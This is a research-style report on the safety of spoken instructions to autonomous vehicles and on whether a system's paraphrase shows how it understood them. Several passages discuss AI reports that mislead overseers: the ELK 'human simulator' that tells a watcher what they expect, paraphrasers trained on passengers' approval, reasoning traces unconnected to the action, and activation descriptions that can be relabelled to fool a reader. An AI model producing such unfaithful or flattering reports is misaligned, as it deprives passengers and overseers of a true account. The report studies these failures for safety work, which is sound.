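# Safety of natural-language control for autonomous vehicles: why a user cannot verify how an instruction was understood

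## How a spoken instruction becomes a driving action

Natural-language control of an autonomous vehicle means telling the vehicle what to do in ordinary words instead of using a wheel, pedals or a menu of driving modes. An autonomous vehicle is one whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for at least part of a trip. A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. Cars and robotaxis have begun to take spoken instructions, and researchers are testing requests that go well beyond naming a destination. In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) tried sentences such as "Please drive gently, I get carsick easily" on a simulated motorway.

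In this report, an *instruction* is what the user says to the vehicle. An *interpretation* is whatever inside the system represents that instruction and shapes the driving. It can be a label, a formula, a plan, or a pattern of activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it runs). The user cannot see the interpretation, so the safety problem is how they could find out, before the car acts, whether it matches the instruction.

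### Cabin, navigation and driving

The consequences of a misunderstood instruction depend on what it controls. People have long used voice commands to control temperature and music. If the wrong window opens, it is briefly annoying and another command corrects it. Navigation commands set a destination, a route or a stop along the way. A mistake there can waste twenty minutes, but the ordinary driving software still handles every junction, and the user has most of the trip to notice. Commands about driving itself, such as overtaking, pulling over or slowing down, immediately change how the car moves in traffic, so an error plays out in seconds and may cause a collision that no later command can undo.

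The boundary between driving commands and other voice commands is loose. Headlights may be in the same voice menu as the radio, but switching them off on an unlit road is effectively a driving error. *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction* (Seegert, Moller and Betz, 2026) sorts passenger requests into five categories, three of which affect the driving. Configuration requests ("Keep more distance to the car in front") change a setting for the long term, so a wrong value can persist without anything drawing attention to it. Cooperation requests ("Turn right when it's possible") trigger a single manoeuvre, subject to the car's own safety checks. Intervention requests ("The traffic light is green") correct the software's reading of the scene. Errors in this last category are probably the most dangerous, because the request is meant to release the car from a stop that its software would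 otherwise maintain.

Where the user sits matters as much as the type of command. A driver who asks for a lane change and gets the wrong one can brake or steer, if they are watching the road. A robotaxi passenger cannot. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) reports that first responders can override these vehicles only through remote assistance or a manual escalation procedure, and that one robotaxi company told US lawmakers its remote operators advise the car on request but do not steer or drive it. A passenger is unlikely to have more control than first responders do, so their best chance to catch a misunderstanding is before the car acts.

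### One instruction, five stages

Suppose a passenger on a city street says "pull over by the white van". Driving software is conventionally a chain of modules: perception detects what is around the car, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control moves the steering and brakes. A spoken instruction goes through several conversions before it enters this chain.

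*Speech recognition* turns sound into text. Cars are noisy, and manufacturers cannot always put a microphone where it would work best. *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions* (Buccoli, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested microphone characteristics against noise recorded in real vehicles and scored the transcripts by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. A transcript with a low error rate can still contain a serious error. If "white van" is transcribed as "right van", only one word is wrong, but the sentence still makes sense and now describes a different vehicle. Some systems, such as the model that Seegert and colleagues use, take the audio directly, so there is no transcript to check.

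*Interpretation* determines what kind of action the user wants. At this stage, "pull over" can be reduced to "stop". Qu and colleagues gave their simulated cars the command "Please pull over and stop the car". Their system's list of manoeuvres includes "stop" but not "pull over", and the simulated road has no shoulder, so the car stops in its lane. The experiment counts the request as completed if the car stops without a collision. That is reasonable for a simulation, but on a real motorway it would leave a stationary car in moving traffic. Errors of interpretation seem to be more common than errors of detail. Seegert and colleagues found six mistakes in 200 translated requests, of which five concerned the category or the action and one concerned a parameter.

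*Grounding* links words such as "that van" or "over there" to things in the scene. The obvious error is picking the wrong van. *LLM-RG* (Saxena, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of street scenes to their variety, moving elements and many similar-looking objects. The standard test is *Talk2Car* (2019), a dataset of street images with free-form commands, such as one to park behind a silver car next to a particular lamppost. A system must draw a box around the intended object, and its answer counts as correct if the overlap with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. *Think Before You Drive* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.6% for its specialised system and 56.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model. Newer models may do better, but in late 2025 the leading specialised system still missed the intended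 object nearly one time in four. Gaze can add information that the words leave out. In *Speak to the City* (2026), a virtual-reality study with 46 participants, a model that combined speech with gaze direction identified the intended landmark on its first choice 83.3% of the time, though landmarks, unlike vans, don't move.

*Planning* produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of positions the vehicle plans to pass through. In its simplest form, this is a list of points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, one for each coming time step. The planner has to decide whether "by the van" means behind it, in front of it or alongside it. If parked cars fill the kerb, a planner that chooses "alongside" will double-park. Tandon and colleagues argue that future systems may need to judge whether an instruction like "pull over here" is feasible, lawful and safe before they generate a final trajectory.

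A planner can also depart from a correct interpretation for good reason. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a simulated German street on which a car approaches a junction at 7.7 metres per second under the command "drive faster". The language model ranked three options. The first was to accelerate into the right-hand lane and the second was to hold speed and move right, but a mathematical check rejected both because they led to collisions. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, avoided a collision but could not satisfy the formalised traffic rules. The system therefore used a fail-safe plan that brought the car to a standstill, although it had registered the command correctly.

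*Actuation* turns the trajectory into movements of the steering, accelerator and brakes. Errors at this stage are physical, as when the car brakes late and stops beyond the van. *DrivingBench* (2026) has vision-language models drive a Toyota Corolla at up to 3.5 metres per second. Its written guidance for the models includes warnings that the car's own limits govern its response to a steering command, that the car keeps moving while the model is computing, and that when a command expires, the car starts braking but is not guaranteed to stop.

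Errors travel down the chain. A planner that receives the wrong van will plan a perfectly good stop beside it.

### Three designs and what the interpretation is in each

Real systems merge or skip some stages of the chain above. They fall roughly into three designs, which differ in what an engineer could inspect to see how the system interpreted an instruction.

In a *label design*, a language model picks one of a few preset labels, and the label selects a driving policy (a rule, usually learned, that maps the traffic situation to an action). The simulated car in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) has three labels, "fast", "comfort" and "stop". Its software transcribes the spoken request and maps it to one of them. In the more elaborate system of Qu and colleagues, a decision model assesses four fixed things about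 each command: whether it calls for harm or law-breaking, whether it is unrelated to driving, how aggressive a driving style it specifies on a scale from 0 to 4, and which manoeuvre it requests. The system refuses a command if the probability that it is unsafe reaches 0.8, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. The interpretation is then a few numbers that anyone could print out, but the printout would be incomplete because the system also passes the user's original words to the step that chooses each driving action.

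In a *formal-command design*, the language model writes a script or a formula that a conventional planner executes. Scripts can be very short. In Song, Lv and colleagues' *Autoware.Flex* (2024), a script names one part of the driving software, one of its parameters and a new value, while Seegert and colleagues use a category, an action and its parameters. Formulas usually come from *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for stating what must hold always (written G), eventually (F), or until something else happens (U). Lin and colleagues define the action "stop" as:

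F G in_standstill(x)

Read aloud, this is "eventually, always, the car is at a standstill", which means that the car stops at some point within the planning period and stays stopped until the period ends. In the experiments, the predicate "in_standstill" is true when the car's speed is within 0.1 metres per second of zero. The formula puts no condition on where the car stops, so a car that halts in the middle of the road satisfies it. To express "pull over by the white van", the formula would also have to require that the car be at the kerb and near a particular object, such as van number 2 in the perception system's list. Even if that formula were correctly structured, it could still refer to the wrong van.

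The system of Lin and colleagues lies between a label design and a formal-command design, because the language model only chooses among named actions and a fixed table supplies the formulas. Other translators write the whole formula from the user's sentence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCP-NL2TL* that such a formula can be grammatically valid and still contain the wrong operator, time interval or scope. Finding such a mistake by reading the formula takes training that passengers generally lack.

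In the third design, called *end-to-end*, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into a vision-language model, which combines images, words and the state of the vehicle into one internal representation, and an action head, which converts this representation into a trajectory or control signals. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how this works in NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an open model that many studies use. The vision-language part receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation. A second network then refines random noise over several steps into values for acceleration and curvature, which give the trajectory. At each step,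 it uses the stored activations of the vision-language part.

Those activations are the model's interpretation of the instruction. An engineer can record them, but the model produces no readable label or formula between receiving the words and driving. Some systems are hybrids. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists models that write the trajectory out as text and others that pair the vision-language model with a separate planner. In the second kind, whatever passes between the model and the planner may be readable.

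A passenger's instruction can enter a vision-language-action (VLA) model as extra text. *Vision and Language* (2026) inserted passenger directives into the prompt of an open driving model and changed nothing else. A companion study, *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (2026), found that the instructions measurably altered the trajectory, and that the differences came from phrasing and clarity as well as grounding. Two sentences that mean the same to a passenger may therefore produce different driving.

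The written explanation, or *reasoning trace*, is text that a model writes before or alongside its action, presented as its reasons. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) quote a typical trace from Alpamayo 1.5 in *Drive the Thoughts*: "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." The model follows this with a trajectory covering the next 6.4 seconds. None of the 150 traces that Yu and colleagues collected described pulling over, which this model rarely or never writes about. The trace is the only part of the output in plain English, but how far it can be treated as the model's interpretation of an instruction varies by system. In Alpamayo, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the model computes the trajectory partly from the trace, and editing the trace changes the trajectory. In *DrivingBench*, the model must give a reason of about thirty words with every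 command, but that reason never changes what the car does.

*Reasoning-action coherence* is the degree to which the actions stated in a reasoning trace match the trajectory produced with it. A match does not show that the reasoning caused the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that a model can write a plausible rationale while its trajectory depends on something else, and that both can score well when evaluators assess them separately.

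### The paraphrase check

In a *paraphrase check*, the system restates the instruction in its own words and the user accepts or rejects the restatement. For example, the system might ask, "You'd like me to stop at the kerb behind the white van. Is that right?" The check appeals to designers because it needs no screen, so it works for a driver whose eyes are on the road and for a blind passenger. Users need no training, because people do the same with one another every day. They also need no technical knowledge, because they never see a label, a formula or a trajectory. The check fits all three designs, since the system only has to produce a sentence.

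A paraphrase check takes time. In tests by Seegert and colleagues, translating a request took 1.7 seconds on average and generating a spoken reply took another 1.8. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 50 metres in that time, so it may have passed the white van before the passenger has even answered. Their system speaks only after the driving software has accepted or rejected the command, so its reply reports the outcome and does not serve as a paraphrase check.

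Aviation has a stricter version of the car's restatement. In a *readback*, the pilot repeats a clearance, which is an air traffic controller's authorisation to proceed, for example to a given altitude. In the *hearback*, the controller listens for errors. When a car restates an instruction, the passenger has to do the hearback without any training. Pilots and controllers can also rely on a good deal of *common ground*, meaning what two speakers both know and know that they share, but a passenger looking at a white van cannot tell whether the car has detected it.

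Software can help check how an instruction was interpreted. *Back-translation* turns a formal specification back into ordinary language so that a person or another model can compare it with the original instruction. If the two do not match well, the system can use *abstention*, which means not acting on an interpretation it rates as unreliable. Wang and colleagues combine the two techniques in a method that returns a specification only if its reliability score passes a threshold set on earlier examples with known answers.

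## Why agreeing on a paraphrase does not settle what the system will do

Designers have a sound reason for making a system restate a request. According to *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025), paraphrasing helps people reach common ground, and users of a machine likewise need to know how it has interpreted them. A paraphrase can tell them this only if the system would have produced a different one had it interpreted the request differently. Passengers cannot check whether that is true because they cannot inspect how the system produces the paraphrase.

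### What the user compares

In symbols, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The user gives an instruction, u.
2. The system forms an interpretation, I.
3. The system speaks a paraphrase, p.
4. The user compares p with u and says yes or no.
5. After a "yes", the system acts on I, in whatever scene the car has reached by then.

The user never sees I. If p sounds right, they infer that I is right and that the car will drive accordingly. This inference can fail in several ways.

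The system may generate its paraphrase from the user's words instead of from the interpretation it will act on. If a passenger says "pull over by the white van", a language model can answer "You'd like me to stop beside the white van" without any input from the software that picked out the van. The answer would be the same if that software had picked a different white van across the junction. Such a paraphrase, called an *echo*, can still expose a speech recognition error, because "white van" wrongly transcribed as "right van" would show up in the reply. It carries no information about any later step that affects the driving but not the paraphrase.

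Training can make echoes more likely. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the general problem with a story about a diamond. One model predicts what a security camera will show, and a second model, the reporter, answers questions about the diamond. The reporter can be a "direct translator", which reports what the first model has computed, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person watching the camera would believe. When a thief rigs the camera, the two give different answers, but the person watching sees nothing wrong with either, so their feedback cannot favour the translator. Developers face the same difficulty if they train a paraphraser on whether passengers say "yes", because passengers will say "yes" to the sentence they expect, whichever van the car has picked. Collecting feedback after the stop, when passengers can see where the car went, would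 avoid much of this problem. The centre received 197 proposed solutions and published counterexamples to the main families of them. Some of those counterexamples rest on openly pessimistic assumptions about what training produces, so they are evidence that echoes are possible but little evidence of how common they are.

Even a paraphrase generated from the system's actual interpretation can be vaguer than that interpretation. "I'll stop by the white van" is equally true of stopping behind it, in front of it or alongside it in the traffic lane, so a passenger who says "yes" has not chosen between them. A longer paraphrase helps, but a trajectory is a list of positions, which would be too tedious to hear read aloud. A picture can be more specific. In *Just Like This* (2026), an experimental graphics interface, users see a translucent animation of the motion the system has inferred and can approve,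 reject or correct it. A car could similarly show its intended stopping place on a screen, though a blind passenger could not use it. The graphics interface also treats moving on as acceptance. In a car, the same rule would count a passenger's silence as approval.

Sometimes the paraphrase p is precise, but the user misreads it in the same way they misjudged their instruction u. A driver approaching a motorway exit says "take the next exit", meaning the one after it, but the car's map counts the approaching exit as the next one. The car replies "I'll take the next exit", and the driver agrees because they interpret the reply using the same assumption that made their instruction ambiguous. To catch the error, the driver would have to doubt that assumption, and if they doubted it, they would probably have phrased the instruction differently.

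The last two failures occur even when I is correct. The *planner may depart from I*, as it did at the simulated German junction, where the car stopped after the command "drive faster". Stopping was right, but a passenger who had just confirmed "drive faster" would not have expected it. The *scene may also change* after the passenger says "yes". If the white van drives off, the system must reinterpret u, and nobody has approved the new interpretation. The car keeps moving during the time it takes to ask again.

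### A confirmation question in a simulated taxi

Braoui and colleagues built a paraphrase check into their simulated taxi. They prompt a language model to restate each passenger request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", in the form "You want me to [action], is this correct?" The model outputs only this question. The software then converts the action to 0, 1 or 2, and that number selects how the car drives.

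This design seems to prevent echoes, since the label comes from the same restatement that the passenger hears. A car that has asked about stopping cannot then produce the label for "drive faster". But the question is very vague. The label selects a policy that learned by trial and error to collect *reward*, a score that a formula assigns to each step of driving. The two driving formulas differ as follows.

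| What the formula scores | "Drive faster" | "Drive more carefully" |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, t, when under 2 seconds | 2 × log(t/2), a penalty | the same |
| Headway, h | 3 × f(h) | 1.5 × f(h) |
| Speed, up to the limit | 3 × speed/limit | 1.5 × speed/limit |
| Speed above the limit | −10 | −10 |
| Jerk | no term | −jerk² |

Time to collision is the gap to the car in front divided by the closing speed. Headway is the time the taxi would need to reach that car's present position. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The curve f comes from 1,341 events in which human drivers followed another car, and it peaks at a headway of about 1.3 seconds. Both formulas also reward stopping for red lights and pedestrians, and penalise collisions heavily.

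When a passenger is asked to confirm "drive faster", the question doesn't mention that the car will also follow traffic more closely, which matters more than the change in speed. Over 25 simulated trips for each policy, the "fast" car averaged 4.508 metres per second and the "careful" car 4.396, a difference of 2.5%, or roughly six seconds per kilometre. Average headway was 2.998 seconds for the fast car and 6.373 seconds for the careful one, so the passenger saves a few seconds but follows the car in front at less than half the time gap. Neither policy had a collision, and a passenger in a hurry might accept the closer following. If the taxi is already at the speed limit, the formula doesn't favour going any faster.

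Reading the formulas wouldn't have been enough to predict how the system would drive either. Both give the highest reward to a headway of about 1.3 seconds, but the careful policy averaged more than six seconds. The difference emerged from training, probably because of the jerk penalty and the lower weight on headway.

The formula for "stop" gives +2 for standing still, 0 for slowing down, and −50 for holding or raising speed. It has no term for where the car stops or what is behind it. The simulated road has one lane in each direction and the taxi cannot steer out of its lane, so it never has to choose where to stop. On a real street, a passenger would want to know that first. Braoui and colleagues also intend "stop" for emergencies, but their design applies no command until the passenger has answered the confirmation question.

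They tested the language model on 33 requests, of which it classified 32 correctly, but they report no trial in which a passenger answered the confirmation question. The model misclassified a request to stop as "drive more carefully". A passenger would probably have caught this error, since the question would have been about the wrong action. One error in 33 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%, so the test is weak evidence of how often the check would be needed.

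When the taxi's planner departs from the request, another language model explains why, which is a partial remedy. That model receives the request, a description of the car's action and a summary of the surroundings, but nothing from inside the policy that chose the action. In one example, it wrote that the taxi was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead", on a road where the taxi cannot change lanes. This may be loose wording for catching up with the cars in front, but a passenger cannot tell whether it is.

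### What a "yes" is worth

How far a "yes" should reassure the user is a matter of probability. Let e be the share of interpretations that are wrong, a the share of correct interpretations that the user accepts, and c the *catch rate*, meaning the share of wrong interpretations that the user rejects. Out of all instructions, a fraction e(1 − c) are wrong and accepted, and a fraction (1 − e)a are right and accepted. The chance of error after a "yes" is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

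P(wrong | yes) = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)a]

The numbers below are illustrative and assume that 5% of interpretations are wrong and that users accept 98% of the correct ones. Out of every 1,000 instructions, the system would then misinterpret 50 and correctly interpret 950, and users would accept 931 of those 950 interpretations.

| Check | Wrong interpretations accepted | Right interpretations accepted | Chance of error after "yes" |
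|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 10 | 931 | 1.1% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 40 | 931 | 4.1% |
| Echo | 49 | 931 | 5.0% |

In the echo row, the car says the same sentence whether its interpretation, I, is right or wrong, so users say yes 98% of the time in both cases. The other 2% of the time, they say no for unrelated reasons, such as mishearing the car. The two 98% figures cancel in the formula, so the risk does not change.

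The catch rate is itself a product. If r is the chance that the error shows in the paraphrase, and n is the chance that the user notices it and says no, then, leaving aside rejections by luck,

c = r × n

The catch rate c is r × n, where r is the share of errors that show in the paraphrase and n is the share of those that the user notices. A catch rate of 20% can come from a vague sentence and an attentive user (r = 0.25, n = 0.8) or from a specific sentence that the user barely listens to (r = 0.8, n = 0.25). These problems need different fixes. Since c can never exceed r, training passengers to listen more carefully achieves little when errors seldom show in the sentence. Paraphrases that are vague or echo the instruction reduce r. A shared assumption reduces n, because the user hears the words that reveal the error as correct.

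The catch rate r probably varies a lot between stages of the system. Seegert and colleagues found few mistakes, and most concerned the category or the action, which a paraphrase would normally reveal. A paraphrase may not reveal a grounding error, because "the white van" sounds the same whichever van the system has chosen. If e is 23.4%, the error rate of Liao and colleagues' specialised system, and r is 20%, the chance of error after a "yes" is still about 20%. The comparison suggests that paraphrases work best on the kind of error that is already rare, although a benchmark score does not predict how often a robotaxi would make mistakes.

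A user's "no" is also informative, but it can mislead because users sometimes reject correct interpretations. With a catch rate of 80%, users reject 40 wrong interpretations and 19 right ones. With a catch rate of 20%, they reject 10 wrong ones and still 19 right ones, so about two in three rejections are mistaken. Some designers make their systems ask less often, partly to avoid frequent pointless questions. The mixed-reality interface in *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) applies a command when the model's stated confidence is above 80%, reports what it understood and lets the user undo the change. It asks first only when confidence is low or several interpretations are possible. This approach is reasonable for a floating window because the user can undo the change, but there is no equivalent of undo once a car has pulled out to overtake.

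Asking the user to confirm a second paraphrase helps less than it seems to, because the same software usually writes both paraphrases and the same user hears them. A user who missed an error the first time because of an assumption about "the next exit" will probably miss it again. In the worst case, the chance of error stays at 1.1% after the second "yes". It would fall to about 0.2% if the second check caught 80% of the remaining errors independently of the first.

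The formula covers only errors in I. Even when I is correct, the car may drive in a way the user would object to, because the planner departs from I or the scene changes. Let d be the chance of this, and let q be the chance that I is wrong after the user says "yes". The chance of unwanted driving is then q + (1 − q)d. With q at 1.1% and d at 3%, again for illustration, the total is about 4%, and a check that caught every error in I would still leave 3%.

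### Producing the paraphrase from the system's internal state

The obvious way to fix an echo is to generate p from I. This is straightforward when I is a label or a short formula, but in an end-to-end model I is a pattern of activations that has to be put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) offers a method for language models that trains two models together. A *verbaliser* describes an activation in English, and a *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain a good deal of information about it.

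Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a good reconstruction score cannot certify what a reader will learn from the words. The proof relies on a consistent relabelling of texts. Write h for the activation, V for the verbaliser and R for the reconstructor, and let π be a rule that swaps texts for other texts and that can be undone. Replace V with a version that applies π to every description, and R with a version that undoes π before it rebuilds the activation. Then

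R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is exactly the same, so the score is too. If π swapped "left" and "right" throughout, the pair of models would work as well as before, but a passenger who read "I'll pull over on the right" would be in a car about to pull over on the left.

A full left-right swap is unlikely in practice, because these models first learn from ordinary English descriptions. Denamganaï therefore also measured how useful real descriptions are, using two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma, a generator wrote a short true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two claims changed. A separate language model, the judge, had to rank the true account first. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. Judges that read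 the conversation itself scored between 92% and 100%, while judges that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

The descriptions thus tended to get the topic right but were unreliable on detail. In a car, that detail could be which van the system has selected. Private codes of the left-right kind did not explain the weak scores, because a reconstructor that had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser worked just as well from its descriptions as the one that had. In another test, a simple classifier could detect from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. A narrow tool that answers a fixed question, such as "which object has the car selected?", might therefore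 serve passengers better than a free description, but this is a guess because none of this work tested a driving model.

### Translation, rules and plain English

The relabelling proof resembles an older argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes "rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist says "Gavagai?" on other occasions and records whether the speaker agrees. This is a paraphrase check between two people. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* summarises his thesis as the claim that translation manuals can fit all the empirical facts and still differ radically in how they translate particular sentences. For instance, every "yes" that fits "rabbit" also fits "part of a rabbit", because the two always appear together.

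Quine limited his claim by adding that the more directly a sentence depends on what people can observe, the less its translations can diverge. "Stop" has an obvious observable meaning, at least for the vehicle's motion. "Drive more carefully" has much less of one, and the headway figures above show how widely its interpretations can vary. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* goes further, arguing that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high.

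Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to continue number series and has passed tests up to 1000. Told to keep adding 2 past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. The pupil had taken the order to mean adding 2 as far as 1000 and then 4 as far as 2000, with the step growing by 2 after each further thousand. If the teacher had asked beforehand for a paraphrase, the pupil could have said "You want me to add 2 each time", and the teacher would have accepted it.

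Saul Kripke sharpened the example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now has to work out 68 + 57. The obvious answer is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
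x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. In a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke observes that he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" in the past. Similarly, suppose a car has said "I'll stop at the kerb" on fifty rides and has done so each time, always on streets without a cycle lane. Those rides fit both the rule "stop at the kerb" and the rule "stop at the kerb, or in the cycle lane if there is one". The passenger finds out which rule the car is following only when it first stops on a street with a cycle lane.

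Kripke's argument applies to cars insofar as a finite run of agreement is consistent with more than one way of continuing. His full conclusion is stronger than the passenger's problem requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that his sceptic doubts whether there is any fact about what someone meant, not just whether we can be sure of it. With a car, there is at least a fact about which state the software is in, and an engineer can sometimes look it up. In Braoui and colleagues' taxi, that state is a 0, a 1 or a 2.

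That narrower point has some experimental support. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models and argue that success on a finite test does not show which rule a model has learned. In their addition experiments, models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, even though the rule for adding was the same. Other models may fail much later or not at all. This matters for a passenger because nobody could tell from the good scores inside the familiar range where the collapse would come.

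Wittgenstein proposes to keep the word "interpretation" for "the substitution of one expression of the rule for another", which this report calls a paraphrase. Any such substitute, he writes, "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". The second sentence has to be understood too, so a misunderstanding can survive any number of paraphrases. He still thought that people can grasp a rule, and that their grasp of it shows in how they act in actual cases. He regarded "Now I know how to go on" as a kind of signal, which we judge by what the person does next. On this view, a system's paraphrase is also a signal, and the evidence for trusting it is a record of what the system did after giving it.

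The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had a more practical objection to plain-language checking. In 1963 H. J. Gawlik described MIRFAC, a compiler (a program that translates instructions into a form a computer can run) that accepted mathematical notation and plain English. One of its aims was to let someone who understood the problem but knew nothing of programming check the instructions for correctness. Dijkstra replied in *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC* that such a person could certainly check them but would not find the errors. He argued that conversation trains people to look for the other person's intentions and "not to notice the nonsense", so the reader will probably be satisfied once they recognise the problem. In the terms used above, he claims that n is low even when r is high. He cites no experiment, and the claim needs one, but it closely describes the passenger's position.

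Part of Dijkstra's argument is out of date. He contrasted the computer, which does exactly what it is told, with a human servant, who is useful because he ignores the literal order and does what his master intended, but who may also do "something completely unintended". Today's language models are much closer to the servant. They fill gaps in an instruction with plausible guesses, which lets them handle "I get carsick easily" but also means they may do something the user did not intend.

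In his later note *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra argued for "narrow interfaces" and for formal notation, whose few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that ordinary language allows. The three-label taxi has a very narrow interface, so a passenger who wants the car to keep its speed and brake more gently has no label to confirm.

### The objection that people manage

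These arguments seem to apply to people as well. A taxi driver who says "Right, behind the white van" may be looking at a different van, but talking to the driver is still useful. If the arguments showed that a system's paraphrase is worthless, they would also show that the driver's reply is worthless, which is false.

Wittgenstein argued that a signpost guides people because there is a regular custom of using signposts, and that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions. On Kripke's reading, we can say that a speaker means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with the community's in enough cases. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the pattern of a rule without following it, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct you. Barman and colleagues similarly argue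 that an ongoing practice holds a human speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases.

The contrast is real, but it is less sharp for vehicles in service than for models under test, because passengers complain, engineers retrain the software and regulators intervene. This correction is slow, applies to a whole fleet and usually comes after the ride is over. Software updates also make past rides a weaker guide to future ones. A taxi driver changes little from week to week, but fifty good rides in an autonomous vehicle are evidence about the software version that drove them, which may since have been replaced.

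Other differences between drivers and cars affect r, n and d directly. A taxi driver looks through the same windscreen as the passenger and is likely to see the same vans. The driver who repeats the instruction also turns the wheel, so an echo is less likely, though people do repeat things without taking them in, as aviation readbacks have shown. Passengers know from a lifetime's experience how people misunderstand one another and when to add "no, the one further along", but they have little idea where a driving model is apt to go wrong. Each of these differences could shrink as cars improve and passengers get used to them. None of them follows from the philosophy, and their size would have to be measured.

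The argument shows that a user who has agreed on a paraphrase cannot be certain what the system will do. The same argument applies to a human driver, a written contract or a thousand test drives. Passengers ride with taxi drivers without such certainty, so its absence is, on its own, a weak reason to reject the paraphrase check.

The argument does not establish the other claim, that a paraphrase cannot usefully raise the user's confidence. In the illustrative calculation, a check that catches 80% of errors cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was. A "yes" is uninformative only when users are as likely to accept a wrong interpretation as a right one (1 − c = a). This is true when the system only echoes the instruction, and for any error that the paraphrase is too vague to express. An echo and a paraphrase that depends on the interpretation I can sound the same to the passenger, so the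 passenger cannot tell how informative their own "yes" is. Someone with access to the system would have to measure this by planting known errors in I and counting how many of them users reject.

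## How well people confirm instructions to one another

Air traffic control provides close to the data needed to measure how well a paraphrase check works. Pilots repeat instructions back to controllers, and some of the repetitions are wrong. Researchers can use recordings to count how many of those errors the controllers caught. Both speakers are trained and use mostly standard words, so the results show roughly the best that repeating an instruction can achieve. Ordinary conversation is less standardized, but it shows more clearly which kinds of reply are useful.

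### Evidence of understanding in conversation

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that telling somebody something takes more than uttering a sentence. The speaker and listener must also reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The content joins their common ground only once they do. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. The same word is also used for linking a phrase such as "that van" to a particular van.

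Listeners supply evidence of understanding in five main ways, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention: the listener keeps looking and shows no sign of trouble.
2. A relevant next turn: the listener answers the question, for example.
3. Acknowledgement: the listener nods or says "uh huh".
4. Demonstration: the listener shows what they have understood, as in a paraphrase.
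5. Display: the listener repeats some or all of the speaker's words verbatim.

Verbatim repetition is an odd choice for the top of the ranking, since people can repeat a sentence they do not understand. Clark and Schaefer themselves distinguish between hearing an utterance correctly and understanding what the speaker meant, and repetition proves only the first. Traum objects to the ranking for this reason in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* and puts demonstration above display, the category that includes verbatim repetition. Traum's order seems right for instructions to a car, because a car could repeat an instruction word for word without understanding it.

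Verbatim repetition is very good evidence of understanding when only the words matter. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number they had just heard more than 70% of the time. A caller who has the digits right has understood the number. Much of what controllers tell pilots is similar, which is a large part of why readback suits aviation.

Clark and Schaefer quote a conversation in which the listener could have repeated a question perfectly while misunderstanding it. One speaker asks who evaluates a property, and the other answers that the building society's surveyor does. The first speaker then explains that they meant who decides the asking price. The answer revealed the misunderstanding because the listener had to interpret the question to produce it. With a car, the equivalent of that answer is the driving, which comes too late to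 serve as a check.

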